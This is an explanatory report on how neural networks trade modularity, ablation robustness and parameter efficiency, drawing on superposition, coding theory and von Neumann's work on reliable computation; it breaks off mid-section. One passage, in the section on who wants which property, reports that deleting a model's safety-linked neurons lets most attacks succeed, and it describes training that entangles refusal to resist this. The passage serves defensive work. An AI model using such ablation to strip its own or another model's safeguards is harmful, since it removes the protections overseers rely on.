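# Trade-offs between modularity, robustness and efficiency in neural network representations

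## What the three properties are and how each is measured

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers choose the number of parameters and training then sets their values, so everything a trained network does has to rely on a fixed number of parameters. Researchers care about three properties of trained networks. *Modularity* is how easily someone can disrupt or edit one behaviour without affecting the others. *Ablation robustness* is how well a behaviour survives when parts of the network are removed. *Parameter efficiency* is how much the network represents or does per neuron or parameter.

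Modularity, robustness and efficiency might conflict. A spare copy of a part protects a behaviour but uses more parameters. Using one part for two behaviours saves parameters but makes the network less modular. Whether a network can have all three properties is an open question, and there is no general proof that it can't. The question is hard to settle partly because each property can be measured in several ways, which can give conflicting results for the same network.

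### A layer with four neurons

A neural network is made of layers of small units called neurons. For a given input, each neuron outputs one number, its activation. The activations of a layer's N neurons form a vector h, a point in N-dimensional space. Two kinds of part do most of the computation in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which contain the neurons, transform the information at each position. A *component* is any part that someone can remove or edit, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer or a single weight.

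A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that the current sentence has a plural subject. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions in the space of activations. If feature i has direction Wᵢ and is present with strength xᵢ, the layer's activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … over all the features present. This is a useful approximation, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several counterexamples. Several directions together span a *subspace*, which may involve every neuron in the layer. A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour.

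Suppose a small language model has a layer of four neurons. The model closes quotations that were opened earlier in the text, and it chooses plural verbs after plural subjects ("the keys *are*"). The first behaviour needs the feature "a quotation is open", and the second needs the feature "the subject is plural". The layer could represent these features in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | What the neurons carry | Can removing neurons separate the two behaviours? | Effect of losing neuron 1 | Features per neuron |
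|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | Neurons 1 and 2 both carry "open quotation", neurons 3 and 4 both carry "plural subject"; later layers need only one of each pair | Yes | None | 0.5 |
| Single | One feature each: "open quotation" on neuron 1, "plural subject" on neuron 2, two unrelated features on the others | Yes | Quotations fail | 1 |
| Mixed | Both features spread over all four neurons, in directions at right angles | No | Both behaviours weaken | 0.5 |
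| Shared | Two features on every neuron, with opposite signs; neuron 1 has both "open quotation" and "plural subject" | No | Both behaviours fail | 2 |

These arrangements are made by hand, and training won't necessarily produce any of them, but they show that the three properties are separate quantities. For example, the paired and mixed layers are equally inefficient, but removing a neuron has completely different effects on them.

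### Modularity

The standard test for modularity, the *double dissociation*, comes from neuropsychology. One patient with damage to one brain region can no longer do task A but can still do task B, while another patient with damage elsewhere shows the reverse. Either case alone is weak evidence, because one task may simply be easier than the other, and almost any injury would then impair the harder task and spare the easier one.

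Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, carry this test over to artificial networks. They remove one candidate part, measure both behaviours, restore the part, and do the same with the other. (Researchers call such a removal an *ablation*.) Write D for the drop in accuracy on the behaviour that a removal targets and C for the collateral drop on the other one. Their double dissociation index is

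DDI = max( min(D₁, D₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0 ).

In a less tidy version of the paired layer, removing neurons 1 and 2 lowers accuracy by 60 points on quotations and 5 on verbs, while removing neurons 3 and 4 lowers it by 50 points on verbs and 10 on quotations. The index is the smaller of the two intended effects minus the larger of the two side effects, or 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. This is a strict measure because a failure on either side brings it down to zero. Saha and colleagues apply the same test to subspaces instead of neurons.

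Many studies have used an easier proxy, which is whether a neuron responds more to one task than to another. But what a neuron responds to can differ from what it affects. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, sorted the neurons of small image classifiers into groups, once by how the neurons reacted to changes in the input and once by how they influenced the output. Groupings based on the same kind of measure mostly agreed, but there was little agreement between the two kinds. What neurons respond to is therefore weak evidence about which behaviours would suffer without them.

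Wiring is also weak evidence of *functional* modularity, which concerns what a network's subsystems do. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) adopts the engineering sense of modularity, in which a system is modular if its elements have strong connections within each subsystem and weak ones between subsystems. This is *structural* modularity, and it can be read off the weights. If someone cut every connection between the left and right halves of the four-neuron layer but gave both halves the same input, each half might still learn a bit of both behaviours. Lange and colleagues cite an experiment of this sort by Béna and Goodman, in which even extremely sparse links between modules did not guarantee that the modules did different things. Conversely, the two behaviours can depend on different neurons even in a layer where everything connects to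 everything. From here on, modularity means functional modularity unless stated otherwise.

To extend the test to more than two behaviours, experimenters remove the parts that matter for each task in turn and measure performance on all the tasks each time. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for six tasks in five language models of two to four billion parameters. They compared the damage to a task from removing its own circuit with the average damage from removing the other five tasks' circuits. For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the difference was 0.7 percentage points under one method of finding circuits and 5.4 under another, so these circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Circuits made of single MLP neurons in the same models were much more specific. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture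 Emerges in Large Language Models*, removed the top 0.1% of neurons for one task in six larger models. This lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain (such as language or physical reasoning) and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. A claim that a network is or isn't modular is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which components the experimenters removed.

### Parameter efficiency and superposition

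Efficiency is commonly measured in two ways. The first is *loss per parameter*. Loss is the error that training reduces, which for a language model is its error in predicting the next piece of text. If two networks have the same number of parameters, the one with the lower loss is more efficient. The second is *features per neuron*, which relates more directly to how a network packs its information. This measure requires a count of the features, which nobody has for a real language model but which is known in artificial settings, where the experimenter puts the features in.

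Elhage and colleagues built such a setting. Their inputs are lists of M numbers, one for each feature. Each feature is absent (zero) with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes the list x through a layer of N neurons, with N smaller than M, and the same matrix, transposed, tries to restore it:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, lets positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with a weight for the importance of each feature. (Elhage and colleagues keep the word "neuron" for layers in which such a function acts on each number separately. The middle layer here has none, so strictly N is a number of dimensions.)

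Without the ReLU, the best this network can do is keep the N most important features and drop the rest. With the ReLU, it still keeps only N if the features are present most of the time, but as they become rarer it starts to represent more than N, in directions that overlap. For example, when a two-dimensional layer represents five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Representing more features than the layer has neurons is called *superposition*.

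Features can overlap with little error if they are rarely active, as the smallest case shows. If two features share one neuron with opposite signs, the neuron's value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the readouts are ReLU(h) for x₁ and ReLU(−h) for x₂. When only x₁ is present, at 0.8, h is 0.8 and the readouts are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. The ReLU removes the −0.8 that would otherwise appear as a false reading of x₂. Errors arise only when both features are present. For example, strengths of 0.8 and 0.5 give h = 0.3, so the readouts are 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.5.

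If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, such collisions happen on a fraction p² of inputs, and the average squared error is p²/3. Reserving the neuron for x₁ and always outputting the average value for x₂ instead gives an average squared error of p/3 − p²/4. At p = 0.05, the error is about 0.0008 with sharing and 0.016 with reserving, so sharing is about nineteen times better. At p = 1, when both features are always present, sharing is worse, with an error of 0.33 compared with 0.08. The same reasoning applies to many features. When all are rare, most inputs that contain any feature contain just one, and the ReLU can filter out much of the interference that one feature causes. Larger layers have a further advantage, because an N-dimensional space has room for only N mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can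 hold grows exponentially with N.

Features per neuron can also be calculated in this model, as the sum of the squared lengths of the Wᵢ divided by N. The squared length of Wᵢ is close to 1 if the network represents feature i and close to 0 if it doesn't, so the sum roughly counts the represented features. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that features per neuron tended to stay at 1 and then, over a wide range of sparsity, at 2. The value 2 corresponds to the shared arrangement in the table, in which features come in pairs of opposite sign.

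It is uncertain how far this carries over to real networks, as Elhage and colleagues stress. The usual evidence for superposition in language models is that many of their neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated features. Superposition would produce such neurons, but they can also arise without it. In the mixed arrangement, let "open quotation" have the direction (½, ½, ½, ½) and "plural subject" the direction (½, −½, ½, −½). Every neuron now responds to both features, even though there are only two features for four neurons and their directions are at right angles, so they do not overlap. When only one feature is present, setting neuron 1 to zero cuts that feature's reading from 1 to 0.75. Deleting the "open quotation" direction from the activation vector removes that reading entirely and leaves the other intact. In the shared arrangement, both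 features lie on the same line, so deleting one also deletes the other.

Barez and colleagues class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were no more features than neurons. Saha and colleagues add that superposition concerns how features share space and does not establish whether one computation can be disrupted without disrupting another, which only an ablation can show.

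### Ablation robustness

The natural way to measure ablation robustness is to remove more and more components and plot how well the behaviour still works. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) gives three points on such a curve for language models on medical tasks. Silencing the most active 1% of neurons cut performance by 20%, silencing 5% cut it by 62.6%, and silencing all of them cut it by 93%. If the curve stays flat for a long way before it falls, the network has *redundancy*, meaning capacity that could be removed without loss while everything else works.

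A network has more than one such curve, because the result depends on how the experimenter picks the components. In the paired layer, removing two neurons at random knocks out one of the behaviours one time in three, but someone who knows the layout can do it every time. The gap between random and targeted removal can be much larger in real models. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, searched language models for neurons that stay highly active whatever the task. (They count every row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, which is broader than the usual sense.) In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they found 90, or 0.0072% of the total. Zeroing those 90 reduced the model's accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks, while zeroing 90 random ones lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only from 71.3% to 70.6%. Random removal had to reach nearly 10% of all neurons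 before it did the same damage.

Attention heads show a milder version of this. According to *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowers its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by about 40 points, while removing five random heads lowers it by about 6. But targeted removal only means choosing components by some rule, and it can do less damage than random removal. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing a small model's attention layers raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to 625. Removing the same number of random layers raised it to 41,154 on average, though the random trials varied widely.

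Removing a component also requires choosing a replacement for its output, because the rest of the network still takes that output as input. *Zero ablation* replaces it with zero, *mean ablation* with the component's average output over some set of inputs, and *resample ablation* with its output on a different input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between the first two for attention heads by writing a head's output as μ + δ(x), where μ is a constant average and δ(x) varies with the input. Zero ablation deletes both terms, while mean ablation deletes only δ(x).

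Each option has a drawback. Zero ablation uses an arbitrary value that a component may never produce in normal use, so later layers can receive inputs unlike any in training. Mean and resample ablation keep activity closer to normal but, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, they delete only the information that differs between the chosen inputs. If every test sentence for the four-neuron layer has a plural subject, the average activation still encodes "plural subject" at full strength, so mean ablation leaves that information in place and the neuron that carries it looks useless. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead proposes a constant chosen to harm performance as little as possible, so that any remaining harm comes from the lost information.

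The choice of replacement value often makes little difference. Han and colleagues got similar results with all three kinds, and ablating the five mathematics heads lowered performance by 41 points with zeros and 36 with means. The choice matters far more when an experiment keeps a circuit and replaces everything else to test whether the circuit is sufficient. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a removal test scored 81%, 74% and 75% with zero, mean and resampled values. When the experiment kept the same components and replaced the rest, the model's prediction was preserved in 33%, 5% and 3% of cases. The 33% is inflated because zeroing the rest of the network also removes the components that were suppressing the prediction. Claims that a circuit is sufficient therefore deserve more suspicion than claims that it is necessary, especially when they rely on zero ablation.

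The word "robustness" has two other senses that are easy to confuse with this one. Engineers call modular systems robust because a fault in one module doesn't spread to the others, and Salatiello lists this containment among the benefits of modular brains. Containment protects the *other* behaviours, but the behaviour whose module failed is lost unless there is a spare copy, as quotations are in the single arrangement once neuron 1 is missing. In machine learning, robustness usually means resistance to hostile inputs, where an attacker leaves the network intact and alters the image or prompt until the output is wrong. Resisting hostile inputs and surviving the loss of a neuron may be linked, since Elhage and colleagues report preliminary evidence that superposition makes networks more vulnerable to small hostile changes in the input. But the two are tested differently, and a good score on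 one is no evidence about the other.

### Who wants which property

People who explain, edit or harden models want different things from them. Someone explaining a model wants small circuits that each do one job. Redundancy makes this harder, because removing one of two copies changes nothing, so a working part can look idle. Some networks also partly compensate for a removed part immediately. Someone correcting a stored fact wants the change to affect only one behaviour. Li and Subramani note that editing methods assume this separability, but the circuits of heads and blocks they tested did not have it. Redundancy is a problem for editing too, since the old fact may survive in another copy. Someone hardening a model against tampering may instead want its refusal of harmful requests to be so entangled with everything else that nobody can remove it and still have a useful model. *Fail-Closed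 Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training with an effect of this kind. In three of four original models, deleting the neurons tied to safety let at least 85% of attacks succeed and lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by less than 8%. After the training, reaching that success rate lowered accuracy by about 19%.

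## The case that finite capacity forces a choice

If spare copies use up parameters and shared parts reduce modularity, a network of fixed size may have to give up some modularity, ablation robustness or parameter efficiency. Coding theory, the mathematics of protecting data against loss, lets us calculate these trade-offs exactly in a simple case. The case is only an illustration, since training a network doesn't involve choosing a code.

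### Ten behaviours on thirty units or twelve

Suppose ten behaviours each need one stored number, x₁ to x₁₀, and each unit (a neuron, say) holds one number. Ten units can store all ten numbers, but with no backup, so if unit 3 fails, behaviour 3 is lost.

One remedy is to keep three copies of each number, which takes 30 units. Losing any two units still leaves at least one copy of each number. The layout is also modular, because deleting the three copies of x₃ removes behaviour 3 and leaves all copies of the other nine numbers in place.

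A cheaper remedy is to keep the ten original units and add two *check units* that mix all the numbers:

c₁ = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀,  c₂ = 1x₁ + 2x₂ + … + 10x₁₀.

Suppose units 3 and 7 held the numbers 4 and 2, and both fail. Subtracting the eight surviving numbers' contributions from the checks leaves two equations, x₃ + x₇ = 6 and 3x₃ + 7x₇ = 26, whose only solution is x₃ = 4 and x₇ = 2. If unit 3 and one check fail, the other check is enough to recover x₃. If both checks fail, all ten numbers are still there. So these 12 units survive any two losses, as the 30 did.

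The two layouts differ when someone wants to remove behaviour 3. In the 12-unit layout, deleting unit 3 alone doesn't remove it, because either check can restore x₃. Removing x₃ by deleting units requires deleting unit 3 and both checks. The other nine numbers remain intact but are no longer protected, so the next unit to fail disables a behaviour. A double dissociation test would not detect this loss of protection. Deleting unit 3 and the checks disrupts only behaviour 3, and deleting unit 7 and the checks disrupts only behaviour 7, so the layout would get a perfect score.

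Protecting k behaviours against any e losses takes k(e + 1) units with copies and k + e with shared checks. The Singleton bound shows that k + e is the minimum. If there are n units and each can take q different values, the n − e units that remain after e losses can form at most qⁿ⁻ᵉ patterns. These patterns must distinguish qᵏ possible combinations of stored numbers, so n − e must be at least k. For a thousand behaviours and two losses, copies take 3,000 units and shared checks take 1,002. Protection therefore adds very few units per behaviour when many behaviours share the checks.

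There are layouts in between. *On the Locality of Codeword Symbols* (Gopalan, Huang and colleagues, 2011) proves that if a lost number must be restorable from only r other units, a code for k behaviours that survives e losses needs at least ⌈k/r⌉ + e − 1 extra units (the brackets mean rounding up). With r = 5 and two losses, ten behaviours need three extra units: one check for each group of five behaviours and one check for all ten. Another option is to use five checks and put each behaviour into two of them. Five checks form exactly ten pairs, so every behaviour gets a different pair.

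| Layout | Units | Units read to restore one lost number | Protection of the other nine after someone deletes behaviour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two checks on all ten | 12 | 10 | None |
| Two group checks, one check on all ten | 13 | 5 | Any one loss for the five in the other group, none for the four in the same group |
| Five checks, a different pair for each behaviour | 15 | 4 | Any one loss |
| Three copies | 30 | 1 | Any two losses |

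All four layouts survive any two losses before a deletion. After a deletion, the 15-unit layout still survives any one loss and uses half as many units as copying, so limited capacity does not force a choice between only 12 and 30 units. The full k(e + 1) units are necessary only if someone must be able to delete any set of behaviours, along with every unit that depends on them, and leave the rest fully protected. If they delete nine of the ten behaviours, the only units left are those that depend on the tenth alone, and there must be at least e + 1 of these. The same holds for each behaviour, and these sets of units cannot overlap, so the total is at least k(e + 1).

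### Losses that nobody announces

The recovery of x₃ and x₇ relied on knowing which units had failed. Coding theorists call a loss at a known position an erasure and a wrong value at an unknown position an error. Mazumdar, Chandar and Wornell (2013) state in *Update-Efficiency and Local Repairability Limits for Capacity Approaching Codes* that correcting s errors takes the same distance as correcting 2s erasures, where distance is the smallest number of units in which two stored combinations can differ. Two checks can therefore correct two erasures but only one error.

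If unit 3 silently outputs 0 instead of 4, c₁ is too large by 4 and c₂ by 12. The ratio of these errors is 3, so a readout can identify unit 3 as the faulty one and add the missing 4. But if units 2 and 4 both silently output 0 instead of 3, the checks are off by 6 and 18. The ratio is again 3, so the readout wrongly corrects unit 3, which was working.

This matters because later layers usually get no signal showing which neurons were ablated. When an experimenter zeroes a neuron, those layers receive only a zero. Copies handle this better than checks do. If the stored numbers are positive and a failed unit outputs zero, a readout that takes the largest of three copies still gives the correct value when any two fail, and it doesn't need to locate the failures. (This may not work if the experimenter replaces outputs with averages instead of zeros, because an average can be larger than the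 true value.) A readout for checks has to locate the fault and solve equations that depend on its location. Doing so takes parameters that the count k + e leaves out.

### A conflict in the definitions

Part of the tension between modularity and robustness does not depend on capacity. By definition, if a behaviour survives the removal of *any* e units, removing e units cannot disrupt it, however large the network is. Removing neurons one at a time would therefore not reveal that the 30-unit layout is perfectly modular.

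The same conflict affects editing. Changing x₃ from 4 to 5 means changing three units in either layout. The 30-unit layout has three copies to update, while the 12-unit layout requires raising unit 3 by 1, c₁ by 1 and c₂ by 3. Mazumdar and colleagues call ease of updating and correction of worst-case losses "directly conflicting properties", because changing one stored item can require changing at least as many units as the code's distance, which must exceed the number of losses the code survives.

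The conflict is milder if losses are random. Mazumdar and colleagues study linear codes whose total size stays proportional to the amount of data. They show that making the chance of losing data arbitrarily small requires the number of units changed per edit to grow with the logarithm of the number of units, and that codes with this slow growth exist. A behaviour could then be fairly safe against accidents but still easy to remove for someone who knows which few units to target.

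A network can be both modular and robust if the experimenter can remove more units than the network is built to withstand losing. Extra capacity helps because each behaviour can then have that many units to itself.

### Removing a direction instead of units

The harm from removing a behaviour in the 12-unit layout also depends on the assumption that removal means deleting whole units. But each behaviour has its own direction in the layer's activations. For behaviour 3 this is w₃, which has a 1 at unit 3, a 1 at c₁ and a 3 at c₂. Instead of deleting those units, someone can read x₃ from unit 3 and subtract x₃w₃ from the whole vector. With x₃ = 4, this lowers unit 3 by 4, c₁ by 4 and c₂ by 12. The layer then contains exactly what it would if x₃ had been 0. This removes behaviour 3, and the other nine still survive any two losses.

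With this kind of removal, 12 units provide clean separation, protection against two known losses and the smallest possible size. The capacity argument therefore depends on what counts as a part. It applies to neurons, heads and other components that an experimenter deletes whole, but not to directions if there are enough dimensions. Saha and colleagues' tests on subspaces suggest that some trained networks do separate behaviours by direction.

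The directions don't need to be perpendicular for this to work. In the example, w₃ and w₇ are nearly parallel (cosine similarity 0.93), but unit 3 reads x₃ perfectly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, explain this by distinguishing a feature's *representation vector*, which the feature adds to the activations, from its *probe vector*, which reads the feature out. Each probe has to be roughly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors, but two representation vectors can point in almost the same direction.

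### More features than dimensions

Ten directions in a 12-dimensional space can be linearly independent, so each can have a perfect probe. This is impossible when features outnumber dimensions. The overlaps can be written as a table in which the entry in row i and column j is how strongly probe i responds to feature j. With perfect probes for M features, the table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is M. But a layer of N neurons can only produce a table of rank N or less. If M is larger than N, some off-diagonal entries must be nonzero.

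The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, with five features in two dimensions, shows how bad the damage can be. Put feature 1 on the horizontal axis and delete that direction. Only the vertical axis is left for the other four. Features 2 and 3 now both point up, with strengths of 0.95 and 0.59, and features 4 and 5 both point down. No readout can tell a strong feature 3 from a weaker feature 2. (It would do less damage to subtract the direction only on inputs where the readout detects feature 1.)

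In a wide layer, a single deletion does much less damage. Suppose all directions have length 1, each feature's probe equals its representation vector, and two features overlap by μ. Deleting one feature's direction then reduces the other feature's reading to 1 − μ² of its original value. For random directions in a 1,000-dimensional layer, μ² averages 1/1,000, so each deletion removes about 0.1% of another feature's reading, and a hundred deletions remove about 10%. The damage from removing a behaviour therefore depends on how many directions it uses and how close they are to the directions that other behaviours need.

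Garg and colleagues worked out how many neurons a layer needs to represent M features with low interference when at most s are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, a classical result shows that a number of neurons proportional to s log(M/s) is enough. If each feature has to be read out linearly, they prove that the layer needs at least on the order of (s²/log s) log(M/s) neurons, and that s² log M is enough. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the number of neurons needed when any decoding is allowed, and roughly quadruples it when the readout must be linear.

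A short argument gives the sufficient number of neurons. If every overlap is below ε/s, then s active features can shift a reading by at most ε, and random directions have overlaps this small once the number of neurons reaches a multiple of s² log M/ε². The necessary number is harder to prove. The table of overlaps has low rank and ones on its diagonal, so a theorem by Noga Alon implies that it has a large off-diagonal entry. Garg and colleagues apply this theorem to every large enough subset of features and conclude that some probe must respond noticeably to at least 2s other features. At least s of those responses have the same sign, so activating the corresponding s features together gives a false reading. Adding an offset and a ReLU to the probe does not improve the bound much.

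This only weakly supports the view that storage forces a choice. The number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons if few features are active at once. The theorem also requires accurate readings on *every* input with at most s active features. On typical inputs, interference of different signs partly cancels, and a network that tolerates occasional mistakes could store more.

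### Limits on computing with shared neurons

A layer can compute far fewer new features from old ones than it can represent. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied networks that compute many logical functions at once, such as "feature A and feature B are both present" for each of a long list of pairs. They proved that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n such features. For 1,000 neurons that is on the order of 100,000, though the proof leaves a constant factor unspecified, which could change this figure a lot. Representing m features without computing them may take only on the order of log m neurons.

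The proof counts the parameter settings a network needs. If one network design must be able to compute any function in a family, and only its parameters determine which one, then each function needs a different setting. A family of F functions therefore requires about log₂ F bits of parameters for almost all of its members. For example, there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to reorder ten features, so a network design that can produce any of them needs about 22 bits. For m features, the requirement grows as m log m. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits and n × n tables of weights connect the neurons, the network has only about n² bits, so n must grow at least as fast as √(m log m). Adler and Shavit extend the argument to networks that are wrong on a fraction of inputs.

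Under this limit, a network that already computes as many features as its parameters allow could compute only about a third as many if it had to keep three independent copies of each computation as backups. *Compressed Computation* (2025) infers from this limit that models probably face strong pressure to squeeze computation into as few neurons as possible. That inference is plausible for a network that is short of parameters, but the theorem is not evidence that any given trained network is close to the limit.

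Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to the limit, and its layout resembles the shared checks. In the simplest case, each output has its own "channel", a random set of neurons used to compute it. With m outputs, each channel has on the order of log m neurons, and each neuron belongs to on the order of √m channels. Deleting a neuron therefore affects many outputs but removes only a small part of each one's channel. The readout averages over a channel and then applies a threshold, so it should often tolerate this loss. The efficient construction thus has some robustness and very little modularity at the level of neurons. Training may also produce this design, since Adler and Shavit report that later work with Dan Alistarh found the same technique in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

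The theorems have several restrictions. They apply only to inputs and outputs that are either true or false. The strongest lower bound assumes that the outputs must come in a given order, and only a weaker bound holds without that condition. The size of the construction grows exponentially with the number of features active at once. The counting argument applies to a design that must be able to compute *any* function in the family. The functions a language model learns may share a lot of structure, in which case a shorter description could be enough.

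### Why checks protect computation less well than storage

Computation also stops the shared checks from working. Suppose two units store 2 and 3, and a third stores their sum, 5, as a check. If the next step squares every unit, the numbers become 4 and 9, but the check becomes 25 instead of 13. A ReLU causes the same problem. The numbers 2 and −3 have a check of −1, and the ReLU turns the three values into 2, 0 and 0, although the check should be 2.

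*Lagrange Coded Computing* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2018) calculates how many computers are needed to get around this when they all apply the same polynomial function to a set of inputs and some fail to respond. The method gives each computer a carefully chosen mixture of the inputs and recovers all the answers from the computers that do respond. With K inputs, a polynomial of degree D and e failures, it needs (K − 1)D + e + 1 computers.

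For ten inputs and two failures, mixing takes 12 computers for a linear function, 21 for a quadratic one, 30 for a cubic one and 39 for a function of degree four. Running every computation on three computers takes 30 whatever the degree, so mixing has an advantage only below degree three. Yu and colleagues prove that no method with linear encoding and decoding needs fewer computers than the better of the two.

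This changes the trade-off. For stored numbers, robustness reduced efficiency very little as long as the behaviours shared their protection, but sharing it sacrificed modularity. For strongly nonlinear computations, separate copies are as efficient as any other method in this setting, so robustness is compatible with modularity but sacrifices efficiency. The result doesn't transfer directly to neural networks, because a ReLU is not a polynomial and the units of a network don't all apply the same function to interchangeable inputs. A network could also decode its numbers, compute with them and encode them again at every layer, but then the decoding parts would need protection too.

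### Reliable computation from unreliable parts

John von Neumann took up that last problem in lectures at the California Institute of Technology. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), he assumed that every basic component, including those that correct errors, gives the wrong output with probability ε each time it operates, independently of the others. If a machine gives its answer on a single wire, it can never be more reliable than its last component. Without correction, errors accumulate until the output is no better than a coin toss.

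His first solution was to run three copies of a machine and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability η, the vote is wrong with probability

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With components that fail once in 200 operations (ε = 0.005), a vote reduces an error rate of 10% to 3.3%, a second round of voting reduces it to 0.8%, and further rounds bring it to just above 0.5%. If ε is 1/6 or more, voting cannot stop the error rate from drifting towards 50%. But every step of the computation triples the size of the machine, so a calculation of 160 steps would multiply the number of components by about 2 × 10⁷⁶, which von Neumann compared to the number of electrons in the universe.

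His second solution, *multiplexing*, replaces every wire with a bundle of N wires. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are active and "no" if at most 7% are. After each operation, an extra stage mixes the wires at random and pushes the share of active wires back towards 0% or 100%. With ε = 0.005, von Neumann estimated that a multiplexed operation fails about 3% of the time with 1,000 wires and less than once in a billion times with 10,000. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that should run for eight hours between errors would need about 14,000 wires per bundle, and he found that around 20,000 would cover a wide range of requirements. Multiplexing also multiplies the number of components by three times the bundle size, which he considered impractical for the machines of his day. According to the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*,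 von Neumann was also dissatisfied with it as an account of the brain, because it required better neurons than real brains could be expected to have.

*Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) credits Dobrushin and Ortyukov with later proving rigorously that the number of components has to grow only by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the circuit's size to the acceptable probability of error. Making a circuit a thousand times larger therefore adds a fixed amount to the redundancy per component. Above a certain level of noise, however, no amount of redundancy is enough. For components with three inputs, Evans and Schulman put this limit at about 21%, while von Neumann's majority vote breaks down at 17%, according to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025).

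A multiplexed machine is as modular as the machine it is based on, because each wire gets a bundle of its own. It is also an extreme version of the 30-unit layout, very reliable and very wasteful. Von Neumann needed this much redundancy because his components keep failing, his correcting parts fail too, and the machine has to give exact answers for hours or years. Gács (1986) writes that information in such a machine decays and "must be actively maintained". A trained network runs on hardware that almost never makes mistakes, and an ablation removes a few fixed parts while the rest work perfectly. Dropout, a training method that silences neurons at random, is closer to von Neumann's setting, but it stops when training ends, and a network that has lost some neurons only has to give good answers most of the time. The factor of 20,000 therefore doesn't indicate how much redundancy a network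 needs to survive an ablation.

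## The case that separate functions exist, but not in single neurons

The capacity argument is much weaker if people can remove a behaviour by subtracting a direction, as in the ten-behaviour example. Saha and colleagues argue that many trained networks allow this. They think researchers often confuse the claim that single neurons are not specialised with the claim that the network's computation is not modular. Two independent computations can each use every neuron in a layer, in which case the modules exist but are "rotated off the coordinate axes". They suspect that the same may be true of the brain, where scans have not reliably separated grammar from meaning at single points in the language areas.

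### Three levels of separation

Saha and colleagues look for a matrix Q that turns a layer's activation vector h into new coordinates, in three blocks:

z = Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest).

The block z_A should hold what behaviour A needs, z_B what behaviour B needs, and z_rest everything else. Modularity has three levels, depending on which matrices are allowed.

At the *unit level*, Q can only reorder the neurons, so A and B separate only if they depend on different neurons. At the *orthogonal level*, Q can be any rotation. A rotation is enough to separate "open quotation" and "plural subject" in the mixed four-neuron layer, because their directions are at right angles even though both use every neuron. At the *linear level*, Q can be any invertible matrix that doesn't stretch some directions far more than others.

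The linear level matters when directions are not at right angles. Suppose that in a layer of two neurons, A has the direction (1, 0) and B has the direction (0.6, 0.8). If A is present with strength 2 and B with strength 5, the activations are h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 4. The formulas x_B = h₂/0.8 and x_A = h₁ − 0.75h₂ recover both strengths exactly. Setting x_B to zero and mapping back gives (2, 0), which is what A alone would produce. A rotation cannot separate A and B this way because it preserves the angle between their directions. Removing B's direction by orthogonal projection would also remove 36% of A's contribution to the reading along A's direction.

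The limit on stretching applies to the *condition number*, the ratio between the largest and smallest factors by which the matrix stretches a vector. A rotation has a condition number of 1. Without a limit, the matrix could separate two nearly identical directions by magnifying the tiny difference between them.

Reordering neurons is a special case of rotation, which is a special case of an invertible map. The most restrictive of these transformations that separates two behaviours therefore describes how the network arranges them.

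For small networks with well-defined tasks, Saha and colleagues fit Q together with two linear readouts, one that must produce the answers to task A from z_A alone and one that must produce the answers to task B from z_B alone. A good fit shows only that each block contains enough information for its task. To test whether the network depends on that information, they run it on new trials. At every time step they compute z, set z_A to zero, map the result back with Q⁻¹ and let the network continue. They then do the same with z_B and calculate the double dissociation index.

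### Results in recurrent networks

The ablation tests used recurrent neural networks of 256 neurons each, which process an input over many time steps and feed their own activations back in. One set of networks learned 11 simple cognitive tasks. Saha and colleagues concentrated on two that have no computation in common. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other, it reports which of two overlapping stimuli is stronger. Another set of networks learned a single task with two versions, in which the network sees noisy evidence about motion and colour and has to report on one and ignore the other.

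The networks also differed in their activation function, which turns a neuron's total input into its output. Softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU and is never negative, while tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1.

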